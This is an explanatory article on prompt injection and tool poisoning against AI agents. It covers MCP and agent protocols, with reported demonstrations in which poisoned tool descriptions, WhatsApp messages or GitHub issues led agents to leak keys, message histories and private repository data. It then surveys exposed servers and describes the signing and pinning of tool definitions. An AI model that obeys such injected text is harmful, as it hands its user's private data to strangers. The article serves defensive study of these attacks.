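# Prompt injection defences and tamper-proof tool descriptions for AI agents

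## How agents read tools and why injected instructions work

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results until it finishes a task. A tool can be almost any operation that a program offers to the model, such as searching, querying a database or sending an email. The model reads a text description of what each tool does, usually written by the tool's developer. It also reads the result of each call as text, which may include words written by strangers. Prompt injection occurs when a third party's text reaches the agent through a tool description or result and the agent follows it as if it were an instruction from the agent's user or developer.

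Prompt injection has larger consequences for agents than for chatbots. A chatbot misled by a web page gives a bad answer, but a misled agent can forward a file or delete a record, using whatever permissions its user has granted it. Developers have tried several defences, including signing tool descriptions so that nobody can alter them unnoticed, limiting how often an agent may act, screening text before the model reads it, and restricting what the agent may do after reading it. How well each defence can work depends on where outside text enters the agent and when it takes effect.

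### One request through the loop

When a user asks an assistant to summarise their unread mail, the application they are running is the host. Most hosts reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard whose *Architecture overview* defines three roles: host, client and server. A server is a program, on the user's machine or elsewhere, that offers tools. A client is a component inside the host that connects to exactly one server, so a host with four servers runs four clients. The host coordinates the clients and communicates with the language model.

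Before the model can do anything about the mail, the host has to find out which tools exist. Each client sends its server a request named `tools/list`, and the server replies with a list of definitions. A mail server's reply might contain this one:

```json
{
  "name": "list_messages",
  "title": "List messages",
  "description": "Return messages from the user's mailbox, newest first.",
  "inputSchema": {
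    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "unread_only": {
        "type": "boolean",
        "description": "Set to true to leave out messages already opened."
      }
    },
    "required": ["unread_only"]
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true }
}
```

The model writes the `name` to call the tool, and the `title` is a label for people to read. The `description` explains in ordinary language what the tool does. The `inputSchema`, or parameter schema, lists the inputs the tool accepts and their types, and can include a short description of each input. The `annotations` label the tool's claimed behaviour; here the server has marked it as read-only. Together, these parts are the tool metadata.

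The model receives a tool's schema and, later, its result, but never its code, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains for its model Claude. The model therefore cannot check whether a tool's description matches what the tool does.

The host then merges the definitions from all its servers into one registry and places them in the model's context, the text the model reads before producing its next output. Anthropic's *Define tools* explains that the company's API builds a system prompt (the opening block of instructions) from the tool definitions and the developer's own text. OpenAI's *Function calling* likewise states that definitions are "injected into the system message" and billed like other input. A host that passes on an outside server's definitions this way puts a third party's text in the same block as the developer's instructions.

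The model now reads the user's request alongside the definitions and produces a structured message that names `list_messages` and sets `unread_only` to true. The host, not the model, acts on this message by sending a `tools/call` request to the mail server, which fetches the emails and returns their text. The host adds that text to the conversation and calls the model again with the definitions, the original request, the tool call and the result together. If the model outputs another tool call, the cycle repeats. Otherwise it writes the summary and the loop ends.

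The host sends the accumulated conversation to the model on every pass, so text that entered early is still present when the model makes later decisions, unless the application trims it. A server may also change its tool list, including the tools' definitions, at any time and notify clients that have requested updates. A notified client typically fetches the new list and gives it to the model, so the model may read a different definition from the one the user approved.

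### Three places where outside text enters

A tool description takes effect before the agent calls any tool. Every definition the host has loaded is in the model's context, so when the model decides how to handle email, its context also includes the descriptions of the calculator, the calendar and any other tools the user has connected. The calculator's description can contain a sentence about how to send email, and that sentence can affect how the agent sends email even if the agent never calls the calculator.

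The security company Invariant Labs introduced the term "tool poisoning" in its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) to describe malicious instructions in tool descriptions, and classed it as a special form of prompt injection. In one of the company's demonstrations, a tool description from one server changed how an agent used an email tool from another, trusted server.

That result is in tension with a design principle of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" one another. The host enforces this by giving each server its own client. This separates the programs, but their descriptions still enter the same model context, so a hostile server can influence how the model uses other servers without being able to see them. Some hosts reduce the exposure by loading definitions only when the model searches for a relevant tool.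 A full description that stays out of the context has no effect on the model, but the host still needs some text by which the model can find the tool.

A hostile tool description looks like a legitimate one because both are instructions. Anthropic advises developers to state when the model should use a tool and how the tool behaves. The *Tools* section of the Model Context Protocol standard (2026) similarly advises servers that store data between calls to state in the description when the data expires, so that the model can take this into account. A model that ignored descriptions would be bad at using tools. A poisoned description differs from a helpful one in its purpose, which a format check cannot detect.

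The parameter schema enters the model's context with the description and also guides the model when it fills in the tool's inputs. Those inputs go to the server, so the schema's text can influence which data leaves the host. Providers offer a strict mode that forces inputs to match the schema. This helps with reliability but doesn't prevent data leaks, because a valid schema can include a field for information the tool should not receive.

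The behaviour labels arrive with the rest of the metadata but mainly affect the host's own code. For instance, a host may skip its confirmation dialog for a tool labelled `readOnlyHint`. Under MCP's rules, clients must treat these labels as untrusted unless the server is trusted. According to a March 2026 post from the Model Context Protocol project, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered during the original review what a client could do with a label it could not trust. The compromise was to call every label a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it. By default, a client should assume that an unlabelled tool may make destructive changes.

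The tool result comes last. It affects the model only after a call, on the next pass through the loop, and its author may be neither the user nor the tool's developer. In the mail example, a server that is not malicious can return the unread messages unaltered, and one of them can contain instructions from a stranger. Error messages reach the model the same way, and MCP recommends that clients show the model the errors from failed tool runs so that it can change its next attempt. A guarantee about the tool's definition, however strong, therefore does not cover the text the tool returns.

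### One stream of tokens

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025) recalls that he coined it to describe mixing trusted and untrusted content in the same context. He complains that many people now use it to describe users persuading a model to say things its vendor doesn't want it to say, which he calls jailbreaking.

Others use one name for both and distinguish direct from indirect injection. In direct injection, the attacker types the instruction into the system. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* cites Kevin Liu, a Stanford student who got Microsoft's Bing Chat to disclose its initial instructions by entering a request. In indirect injection, the attacker has no access to the system but writes something that the system will later read. Wallarm's *Attacking the MCP Trust Boundary* credits Kai Greshake and colleagues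 with the standard paper on this, from early 2023. Poisoned tool descriptions and hostile emails are both indirect, and the victim is typically the agent's own user.

Both kinds work because a language model reads the developer's rules, the tool definitions, the user's request and the stranger's email as a single sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts what should come next. Hosts mark which part came from whom, and developers train models to give some parts more weight than others. But the marks are also tokens in the sequence, and the weighting is learned behaviour. Models usually follow it, though no mechanism outside the model enforces it.

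Databases once had a problem that looks much the same. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to a database, and for years many websites built those commands by pasting a visitor's input into the text of the command. A visitor who typed a fragment of SQL could thereby get the database to run it. The remedy is the parameterised query, which leaves a gap where the input belongs:

```sql
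SELECT subject FROM messages WHERE sender = ?
```

The program sends this command and the visitor's input to the database separately. The database determines the command's structure from the command alone, then uses the input only as a value to compare with stored senders. This prevents any input from becoming a command, including inputs nobody has thought of yet.

In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that parameterised queries, the remedy for SQL injection, do not carry over to current language models because these models have no inherent distinction between data and instructions. A database can store or compare a value without interpreting it, but a model summarising an email has to process the email's words, and it does so with the same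 machinery that it applies to the user's request. David C describes detecting suspicious text, training models to prefer real instructions, and highlighting which text is data as attempts to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection.

Willison and David C both trace prompt injection to untrusted text being in the same place as trusted instructions. Willison named it after SQL injection because he saw the same underlying problem in both. David C calls the comparison dangerous, but his worry is mostly practical. He has met experienced security staff who hear "injection" and assume prompt injection can be fixed as completely as SQL injection can.

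David C prefers to describe the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges induces to act for them. The agent fits this description because it can open the user's mailbox, while the stranger who wrote the email cannot. On this view, it is sensible to assume that the model will sometimes be fooled and to limit the damage with ordinary code that does not depend on the model's judgement. David C quotes a simple rule for doing this, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Under this rule, a mail assistant would lose access to sensitive tools as soon as it opened a message from an unknown sender. This is safe but rather restrictive, because much of a mail assistant's work is reading such messages.

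The argument applies only to what happens inside a model. A system around the model might still be able to keep instructions and data apart, and David C himself points developers towards designs that attempt this.

### Other interfaces with the same weakness

Agents can get tool metadata from web pages as well as from MCP servers. WebMCP, a proposed web standard, lets a page offer tools directly to a visiting agent. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft, *WebMCP*, describes these tools as JavaScript functions with natural-language descriptions and structured schemas, and the page acts much like an MCP server running in the browser. The draft is not an official web standard, but Chrome for Developers (2026) was inviting websites to join a trial of it in September 2026.

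Attacks enter in almost the same ways when web pages supply the tools. In its security advice to agent developers, Chrome for Developers (2026) distinguishes malicious tool definitions from contaminated outputs, where an otherwise trustworthy site returns content containing instructions, such as a user comment. A group at the W3C (2025), the web's main standards body, had earlier sorted the attacks into those through metadata, outputs and inputs. The setting is riskier than MCP, however, because people generally connect an MCP server on purpose, whereas an agent may encounter a page's tools just by visiting, often while its user is logged in to the site.

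Agents also describe themselves to other agents. Under the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an agent publishes an Agent Card, which other agents consult when deciding where to send work. The trimmed version in Google Cloud's *AgentCard* contains a name, a description, a version, a list of interfaces and a list of skills. In the demonstration system of Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026), the host agent put every stored card into the prompt that asked a model to choose an agent. In such a system, the model reads the cards before choosing, as it does with tool descriptions, so a card can influence the choice even when its agent gets no work. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists poisoned descriptions as a threat to both protocols.

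Ordinary web pages, emails and shared documents have no tool metadata. They reach the agent through tool results or through the browser it runs in, and anyone who can post a comment or send a message can write some of this content. The text goes through no approval step, and in most cases it has no publisher who could vouch for it.

### The lethal trifecta

Whether an injected instruction does serious harm depends on what the agent can do. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that together allow data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that tell the agent to read private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents this kind of theft.

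The mail assistant already has two of the three, because a mailbox is private and anyone can write to it. The third, a way to send data out, is easy to add by accident. A tool for sending mail provides it, but so does any tool that can make a web request, even just to load an image, and so does a link that the user might click. Willison notes that when vendors discovered such flaws in their own products, they usually fixed them by blocking the route that let data out. Users who combine tools themselves have no vendor to do this for them.

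The MCP project's March 2026 post argues that the risk of a tool that searches email depends on which other tools the user combines it with in a session. A user can review each server separately, find nothing wrong, and still end up with all three capabilities in one agent. Behaviour labels have the same limitation because they describe tools one at a time.

The trifecta is a test for data theft and does not show that an agent is safe in other ways. An agent with no outward channel can still delete files or alter records on a stranger's instruction. The test also does not measure how often an attack would succeed. Models do not respond the same way every time, and Willison says only that there is a "very good chance" that an agent will obey.

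### Terms for defences and measurements

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of data. With a secure hash function, changing a single character of a tool definition changes its hash, and it is infeasible to construct a second definition with the same hash. A host that stores the hash of an approved definition can therefore detect any later change to it. Invariant Labs recommended this kind of check when it described tool poisoning.

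A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular secret key signed exactly this data. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature to learn where a tool description came from and whether anyone has altered it since, but a description that passes can still be harmful.

A rate limit caps how many requests or actions a system allows in a given time. MCP requires servers to limit the rate of tool calls, but in a tool poisoning attack the server itself may be malicious. A host therefore needs its own limit to be protected from its servers.

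The attack success rate is the share of attack trials in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Studies define success differently, so their rates are not always comparable. One may count every attempt by the agent to make the forbidden call, while another counts only cases in which data leaked. Even a low success rate can leave a system exposed to repeated attacks. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 20 of them has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Willison says of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks that this is "very much a failing grade" in web security.

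## Attacks reported in the field and surveys of exposed servers

Calculating an attack success rate requires the number of trials, which reports from outside the laboratory rarely include. These reports cover demonstrations, incidents and surveys. In a demonstration, researchers attack a system they set up themselves. One success proves that a weakness exists but gives little idea of how often the attack would work. In an incident, someone attacks people without their consent. In a survey, researchers count the systems that are exposed, flawed or suspicious, whether or not anyone has attacked them. None of the three compares the same attack with and without a defence, so they cannot establish whether a defence works.

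Writers on the subject often mix attacks in the field with demonstrations. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), lists among its "real-world" security issues two attacks that Invariant Labs, the company that named tool poisoning, carried out as demonstrations.

### Invariant Labs' demonstrations in 2025

On 1 April 2025 Invariant Labs published its first demonstrations of tool poisoning, against the coding agent Cursor. The company connected Cursor to its own server, which offered a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description also contained instructions for the agent to read certain files on the user's machine. When the user asked for a sum, the agent read a configuration file that typically holds credentials for other MCP servers, and the user's private keys for logging in to remote machines. It sent both to the server as an extra input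 to the addition.

Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog left out part of the input, so a user who approved the sum also approved a leak that the dialog did not show. Invariant Labs attributes the problem to the model seeing the whole tool description while the user usually sees a simplified version.

Trail of Bits, a second security company, soon described a related attack in *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025). A poisoned tool description makes the model forward the user's conversation to the attacker. The description can limit this to specific conditions, so a user who tries the tool briefly may see nothing wrong.

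Approving a tool once does not help if its description can change later. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated this on 7 April. The agent had access to a trusted WhatsApp server and a second server that Invariant Labs controlled. At installation, the second server offered a harmless tool that returned a fact of the day, and the user approved it. The next time it launched, the server supplied a different description that changed how the agent used the WhatsApp tool. The agent then sent the user's message history to the attacker through WhatsApp.

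People often call this kind of change after approval a "rug pull". The attack worked because some hosts showed users the description at installation but did not tell them when it changed. The NSA describes this gap more generally, noting that an approved server can often gain new capabilities or access to new data without a new approval. Isolating the malicious server would not have helped, because the attack worked through its description alone.

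Two days later the company added a version of the attack with no malicious server. The attacker only sent the user a WhatsApp message, and the agent leaked the user's contacts after reading it. Invariant Labs had to adapt the text to its new setting and found this attack slightly harder. Its researchers suggested that models may treat tool results as less authoritative than tool descriptions, though this is unconfirmed. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) reports a small test on four hosts in which poisoned error messages, which are also tool results, had higher success rates than poisoned descriptions.

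The company's GitHub demonstration, on 26 May, did not need a malicious server either. GitHub hosts programmers' code in public and private repositories, and anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public one. For *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), Invariant Labs set up a demo account with both kinds of repository and planted instructions in an issue on the public one. The researchers then asked an agent running on the model Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent read the issue, opened the private repositories and published what it found in a proposed change to the public repository. The leak included the names of private projects and the demo user's salary and plan to move to South America.

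The agent could access all of the account's repositories, although the task concerned only one. Invariant Labs stressed that GitHub's MCP server code had no flaw and that GitHub could not solve the problem by changing that code alone. It recommended restricting an agent to the repositories it needs, for instance by allowing only one per session. The host in the demonstration asks users to confirm each tool call by default, but many users choose to always allow such calls.

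The NSA also blames the broad access, but attributes the leak to "malicious or compromised tools". In the original demonstration, the tools were trustworthy and worked as intended. The hostile text came from an issue filed by a stranger, so vetting the tools would not have prevented the leak.

GitHub (2025) announced in August that its MCP server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. This blocks one common way for credentials to leak. The scan would probably not have caught the salary or the moving plans, which do not look like credentials.

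### Disclosures in 2026

In June 2026 Microsoft described a poisoned tool in a company's finance department. The case is an illustration, which Microsoft calls an "attack pattern" and uses to explain where its own security products could intervene.

In the story, a finance team builds an agent to help with invoices. The agent can use the company's list of approved suppliers, its email and an outside server that checks bank details. A manager approves the server without a separate security review. Later, one of the server's developers changes the tool's description but not its name or user-facing summary. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent follows the new description, gathers the last thirty unpaid invoices and sends a summary of them to the outside server along with its query. The analyst sees a normal answer, and the agent had permission for every step. Microsoft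 notes that this works when a changed description does not trigger a new approval.

Microsoft adds that attackers used such techniques in 2026 against "a growing range of enterprise agents", and that it does not disclose details of any affected organisation. There may well be real victims behind the illustration, but Microsoft gives no number of attempts, successes or losses, so its remark cannot be used to estimate how common these attacks are.

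Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had broken AI agents in different ways within about ten days in July. One of them, Manifold Security, studied Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Anthropic's model act in the user's browser. Manifold found that any other extension in the same browser could start one of Claude's nine built-in tasks and make it read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Claude's extension waited for a click before starting a task but did not check that the user had made it. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, or critical if the user had switched on a mode in which Claude acts without asking.

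The other extension fakes the user's permission for a task that Anthropic wrote, which makes Claude's extension a confused deputy. This is not quite prompt injection, because the other extension supplies no instructions for the model to follow.

A demonstration from June fits the usual definition better. *WhatsApp Messages on Android Expose New Gemini AI Security Risk* (Harvey, 2026) reports that researchers at SafeBreach Labs sent a WhatsApp message to an Android phone. Google's assistant Gemini read the notification, followed instructions in the message and leaked the user's data. Invariant Labs had used a WhatsApp message against a different company's agent more than a year earlier, so the weakness was not new or limited to Gemini.

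### The postmark-mcp incident

The best-documented attack on real users of an MCP server used malicious code in the server itself, not prompt injection. In September 2025 someone published a package called postmark-mcp on npm, the public registry from which JavaScript programmers download code. The package let an agent send email through Postmark, a service that sends email on behalf of other companies' software. The first fifteen versions did only that, but version 1.0.16 also sent a hidden copy of every outgoing email to an outside address.

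Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package, which impersonated the company and stole users' emails. According to Koi, the security company that detected the change, the attacker copied the code of Postmark's real MCP server and published it under the same name. OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, also lists 1.0.16 as the first malicious version (*MAL-2025-47604*, 2025).

The postmark-mcp attack changed the tool's code but apparently not its metadata. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* compared versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.18 and found only one notable difference, the line that adds the hidden recipient. That line is in the function that assembles the email, separate from the tool's name and parameter schema, which the agent reads. No one seems to have published a direct comparison of the two versions' metadata, so this is an inference from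 the code, though a fairly safe one.

The agent called an email tool because its user wanted to send an email, and it could not see the hidden copy. No text misled it, and Snyk distinguishes this backdoor from attacks that work through prompts. A host that compared the tool's description with an approved version, signed or not, would have found no difference.

The postmark-mcp package was harmless for only about two days. Snyk dates its first version to 15 September 2025, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates version 1.0.16, the first malicious one, to 17 September. These dates make it hard to believe Koi's account that the attack exploited trust built up over fifteen versions in a tool that had become part of developers' daily work.

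It is also unclear how many people the attack harmed. Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen each day. It assumed that 20% of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, and that each of these represented an organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day, for a total of about 300 organisations. Koi, which sells protection against such packages, described this as guesswork. ThaiCERT puts total downloads before the package's removal at a little over 1,643, which may include repeat downloads by the same organisation and downloads of the harmless versions. None of these accounts includes a victim's name or a count of stolen emails. The package had disappeared from npm by 25 September, but installed copies would have kept forwarding email until their users removed them.

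OSV also has a 2026 entry, *MAL-2026-5481*, for another npm package, mcp-server-postgres. It lists both recorded versions as malicious, so the package had no harmless period in which to build trust. The entry is evidence that someone published a malicious package under a plausible name, but it doesn't indicate how many people installed it.

### Counts of exposed servers

An exposed server is one that anyone on the internet can reach. If it also lacks authentication, a stranger can call its tools without going through an agent. This mainly endangers the server's owner, whereas prompt injection mainly endangers the agent's user. Surveys of exposed servers therefore mostly measure how carefully people deploy MCP. Requiring a login would keep strangers out of an open server, but it would not have protected the GitHub user in Invariant Labs' demonstration, whose agent had logged in properly.

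The largest of these surveys is *MCP Servers on the Internet* by Censys, a company that scans the public internet. Censys began collecting data on 24 April 2026 and four days later had found 12,520 MCP services at 8,758 internet addresses in 56 countries. By 6 May the total was over 21,000, though part of that increase probably came from the scanner finding servers that were already online.

Censys asked each server for its list of tools but did not run any of the tools. It then sorted the services by their tools' names, classing 1,056 as giving access to databases and 687 as giving control of a computer, for example by running commands. A name is weak evidence of what a tool does, and some of the tools may not work. One server appeared to offer a company's passwords and keys, but Censys judged that it was most likely a honeypot, a decoy set up to attract attackers. Another advertised openly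 poisoned descriptions and had "malicious" in its name, and Censys considered it a constructed example.

The often-quoted figure of 40.55% comes from *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026). The researchers gathered 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines that index internet-connected systems and tried to open an MCP session with each. Of these, 7,973 responded as live MCP servers. The researchers checked a random 100 by hand and found one that was not an MCP server.

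Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without authentication. Another 2,312 (29.00%) required a fixed key or token. The remaining 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorize one service to act on their account with another.

Zhou and colleagues also examined a random sample of the open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One was a company's internal customer database, from which anyone could retrieve more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. This exposure of real people's data is confirmed, but the study does not report that anyone stole it. The sample suggests that many of the servers in the 40.55% are not worth attacking, but a few are.

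Servers with authentication had problems too. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of the OAuth servers end to end and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in all. Some could let an attacker take over a user's account. The 119 were those the team could test after excluding duplicates, broken servers and those with strict company access controls. They are not a random sample, so the result may not hold for all 2,428.

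Other surveys found much smaller totals. *Exposing the Unseen* (Goldberg) reports a search by the security company Knostic. *May 2026* (Saleme, 2026) cites figures from the security company Trend Micro. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) combined eleven sources of possible servers and actively tested those that responded.

| Survey | Date | Servers found | Further result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 28 April 2026 | 12,520 services | Listed tools without running them |
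| Zhou and colleagues | Published May 2026 | 7,973 | 40.55% had no authentication |
| Goldberg | Undated | 1,862 | All 119 checked by hand listed their tools to anyone |
| Trend Micro, as given by Saleme | Published 28 April 2026 | 1,467 | Up from 492 in July 2025 |
| Padilla | July 2026 | 640 | 91.8% of the 414 tested had no OAuth |

Censys's total is more than eight times the one Trend Micro published on the same day. The two surveys looked in different places, used different tests for what counts as an MCP server, and counted different things. Censys counts services, and a single address in its data hosted 177 of them. The population also changes quickly. Of 464 servers Padilla confirmed in one round of measurement, 41.6% were gone three days later. Trend Micro's comparison of its own counts over time is better evidence of growth than any comparison between surveys.

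The percentages also need careful reading, because Padilla's 91.8% is the share of servers without OAuth, which includes servers that use a key or token instead. On that measure, the figure from Zhou and colleagues would be 69.55%. Coincidentally, Padilla reports 687 tools that can run system commands, exactly the number of services that Censys had put in its system control category three months earlier. The two numbers describe different things in samples of very different sizes, so it would be unwise to treat one as confirming the other.

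### Flaws and suspicious descriptions in published servers

Other studies examined the servers' code, where many of the problems are familiar. In 2026, Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, disclosed flaws in three MCP servers that connect agents to databases. The flaws included missing authentication and SQL injection, which parameterised queries prevent. A flaw in one of the three servers scored 10.0, the highest score on the standard severity scale. Padilla tested 414 live servers and found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting to the servers' owners.

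Automated searches can greatly overstate such problems. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* used AI to look for flaws in more than 19,000 repositories of MCP servers, and only 4.1% of the flaws the AI identified were exploitable. Trend Micro estimated that 600 to 1,650 of the repositories (3.1% to 8.6%) had an exploitable flaw.

Li and Gao's survey is the most relevant to tool poisoning because they examined tool descriptions as well as code. In late June and early July 2025, they collected 67,057 server entries from six public registries, the catalogues where users look for MCP servers. Their scanner found 833 servers with exploitable flaws in their code and 18 with suspicious descriptions. Both numbers come from the four registries that link to code stored elsewhere. Those four had 52,539 entries in total, so dividing by 67,057 would understate the rates.

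Li and Gao read the 18 suspicious descriptions and found that most were proofs of concept, including servers deliberately made vulnerable for teaching. Five others told the model to use another tool, apparently without malice, which could lead an agent to call the wrong one. The survey thus found almost no sign of real attackers poisoning descriptions in the summer of 2025, but it could easily have missed some. The scanner looked for suspicious phrases and attention-grabbing labels, and a poisoned description written like ordinary documentation would contain neither. A registry search also cannot detect a server that changes its description later, as the one in the WhatsApp demonstration did.

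Zhou and colleagues cite an analysis by Hasan and colleagues of 1,899 open-source servers, which reported tool poisoning in 5.5% of them. That is more than a hundred times the share that Li and Gao's scanner flagged. The gap probably reflects differences in the scanners' criteria for flagging more than differences in how many attackers were active.

Li and Gao also found ways for an attacker to take over a server that was harmless when its author listed it. Some authors had accidentally published their GitHub access tokens in a registry. Five of the nine tokens found still worked, and an attacker could have used them to rewrite the tool descriptions in the authors' repositories. Another 516 registry entries linked to GitHub account names that their owners had deleted or changed and that anyone could register again. Li and Gao do not report that anyone had done so, but after such a takeover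 the same link would give users a stranger's tool descriptions.

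## How signing and pinning tool descriptions works, and what it guarantees

An attacker who takes over a publisher's repository can replace a tool description that users have already approved. A host can detect the replacement by requiring a digital signature from the publisher, which verifies where the definition came from. It can also pin the definition by storing a hash of the version its user approved and checking every later version against that hash, which reveals any change. Neither method evaluates the instructions in the description.

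### Signing and pinning one definition

Take the `list_messages` tool from the mail example. Its publisher first decides which parts to sign. Sharif (2026), in *MCPS*, a proposed security layer for MCP, selects the tool's name, description and parameter schema, plus the web address of its author. A program then writes those parts in a standard form:

```json
{"author_origin":"https://mail.example","description":"Return messages from the user's mailbox, newest first.","inputSchema":{"properties":{"unread_only":{"description":"Set to true to leave out messages already opened.","type":"boolean"}},"required":["unread_only"],"type":"object"},"name":"list_messages"}
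```

The standard form is a single line with no spaces between items and the keys in alphabetical order at every level. It is used only for the calculation, and the model still receives the ordinary definition.

Next, the program hashes this line. Sharif's design uses SHA-256, which produces 64 hexadecimal characters regardless of the input's length.

The program then uses the publisher's private key to compute a 64-byte signature from the standard form. The server sends this signature with the definition.

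The publisher also has to get the matching public key to hosts, and each host needs an independent reason to link that key to the publisher. A key that arrives only with the definition proves little about who published it, because an impostor can generate a key pair and send its public half too. The key might instead be built into the host application, come from a registry the host trusts, or come with a statement signed by an authority whose key the host already has.

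When the definition arrives, the host rebuilds the standard form from it and checks the signature with the public key. The check fails if even one character differs from what the publisher signed. If it passes, the host shows the definition to the user and, if the user approves, stores the hash under the server's address and the tool's name. Whenever the host refetches the tool list, it hashes the definition it receives and compares the result with the stored hash. It loads the tool without asking if the hashes match; otherwise, it either refuses the tool or shows the user the new version and asks again.

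The host has to compute that hash itself, because otherwise a hostile publisher could sign a new description and keep sending the old hash. Sharif's verification steps have the client compare the stored hash with the one it received from the server, but don't mention recomputing it.

Pinning also works without signatures. A signature mostly helps with the first approval, when the host has no earlier version to compare.

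### Why the standard form matters

JSON allows many ways to write the same data. In Sharif's example, JavaScript writes the number 1.0 as `1` and Python writes it as `1.0`, so the hashes differ even though the value is the same. Hashing and signing are repeatable only if every program starts from the same bytes. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS) is designed to ensure this by fixing the order of keys, the spacing, the escape sequences and the number format. It is published as RFC 8785 in the document series of the IETF, the main standards body for internet protocols. Sharif's proposal and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) both use JCS.

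JCS doesn't add or remove fields, so two programs can follow it correctly and still produce different text to sign from the same data. One might write an empty field as `"capabilities":{}` while the other leaves it out. A2A therefore adds a rule for its Agent Cards, the documents in which agents describe themselves. Before signing or verifying a card, a program must omit fields that have their default values, unless the specification marks them as required or optional. Here "optional" means that the format records whether the sender set the field.

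Capiscio, a verifier written in Go, did not follow this rule. It included the fields `protocolVersion` and `capabilities` even when they were empty, while Google's Python library left them out. As a result, Capiscio rejected cards that the library had signed correctly and nobody had tampered with.

A Python implementation had the opposite fault. When removing empty fields, it also removed meaningful values such as 0 and `false`, until a developer submitted a correction. This kind of mistake is more dangerous than a false alarm because two cards that differ only in whether such a value is present would have the same standard form, so a signature for one would also pass for the other.

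### Four designs

Signed Agent Cards are part of A2A version 1.0. Three other designs are proposals for MCP. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025) propose signed and versioned tool definitions in *ETDI* and have published demonstration code. Sharif's *MCPS* is an Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit to the IETF, and its opening notice allows others to cite it only as work in progress. The IETF's page for the first version, from March 2026, lists no responsible area director, the official who would oversee its progress towards a standard. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a way to vouch for whole servers. The company Enclawed already uses this method in its own agent software.

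| Design | What the signature covers | Who holds the signing key | How a key stops being valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A 1.0 | The Agent Card | The agent's publisher | The operator decides |
| ETDI | Name, description, input and output schemas, version, permissions | The tool's provider | The client flags tools signed with a key it does not trust |
| MCPS | Name, description, input schema, author's address; separately, every message | The tool's author, usually with a credential from a trust authority | Expiry; revocation checks, compulsory only at the highest level |
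| Server attestation | The server's identity, version and clearance, but not its tools | A signer whose public key the host's operator has pinned | Expiry; no revocation service yet |

According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an A2A signature identifies the key that made it and gives the address of a set of public keys. A client that fetched keys from whatever address a card supplied would accept an impostor's card signed with the impostor's own key, so the client has to decide beforehand whose keys it will accept. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a guide for operators, includes this decision in a trust policy, along with how to obtain keys, which algorithms to allow and what to do about revoked keys.

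A2A publishers may sign their cards, and clients should verify any signature they find. In the agent framework AG2, developers have to switch on signing and verification separately. According to AG2's *Card Signing*, someone who alters a card can direct an agent's calls to another host or remove a login requirement. However, that person can also delete the card's signature, so verification protects only clients that refuse unsigned cards.

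ETDI covers more of the tool definition than MCPS does. Any change requires a new version and a new signature, and the client asks the user to approve the tool again, even if the version number has stayed the same. If a server offers an older version than the one the user approved, the procedure sketched by Bhatt and colleagues logs a warning and leaves it to local policy whether to allow that version. The choice matters because a signature remains valid after the publisher withdraws the definition, perhaps because of a flaw.

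ETDI does not prevent a hostile publisher from putting malicious instructions in a tool description, because the publisher can sign that description with their own key. Invariant Labs used the term "tool poisoning" for such instructions. Bhatt and colleagues claim that ETDI counters tool poisoning, but they define it as a malicious tool posing as a legitimate one.

They also claim that it prevents tools from being changed after approval. Their example is a wallpaper tool whose provider alters the code on the server so that the tool also uploads the user's financial documents. The tool's definition stays the same, and its version number is still 1.0. For such cases, the paper suggests adding to the signed definition a hash of the tool's API contract, the formal description of the requests its server accepts. This would expose a change in the contract, but a dishonest provider could leave the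 contract alone and change only what the code does in response to the same requests.

Sharif grades connections from level 0, with no verification, to level 4. From level 3, tools must be signed, and a trust authority must have checked that the operator controls the server's address. If a pinned definition changes, the client by default alerts the user at levels 1 and 2 and rejects the tool at levels 3 and 4. Only level 4 requires the client to check for revoked credentials. At that level, a client that cannot reach the revocation service must refuse the connection, though it may rely on a saved answer for up to five minutes by default.

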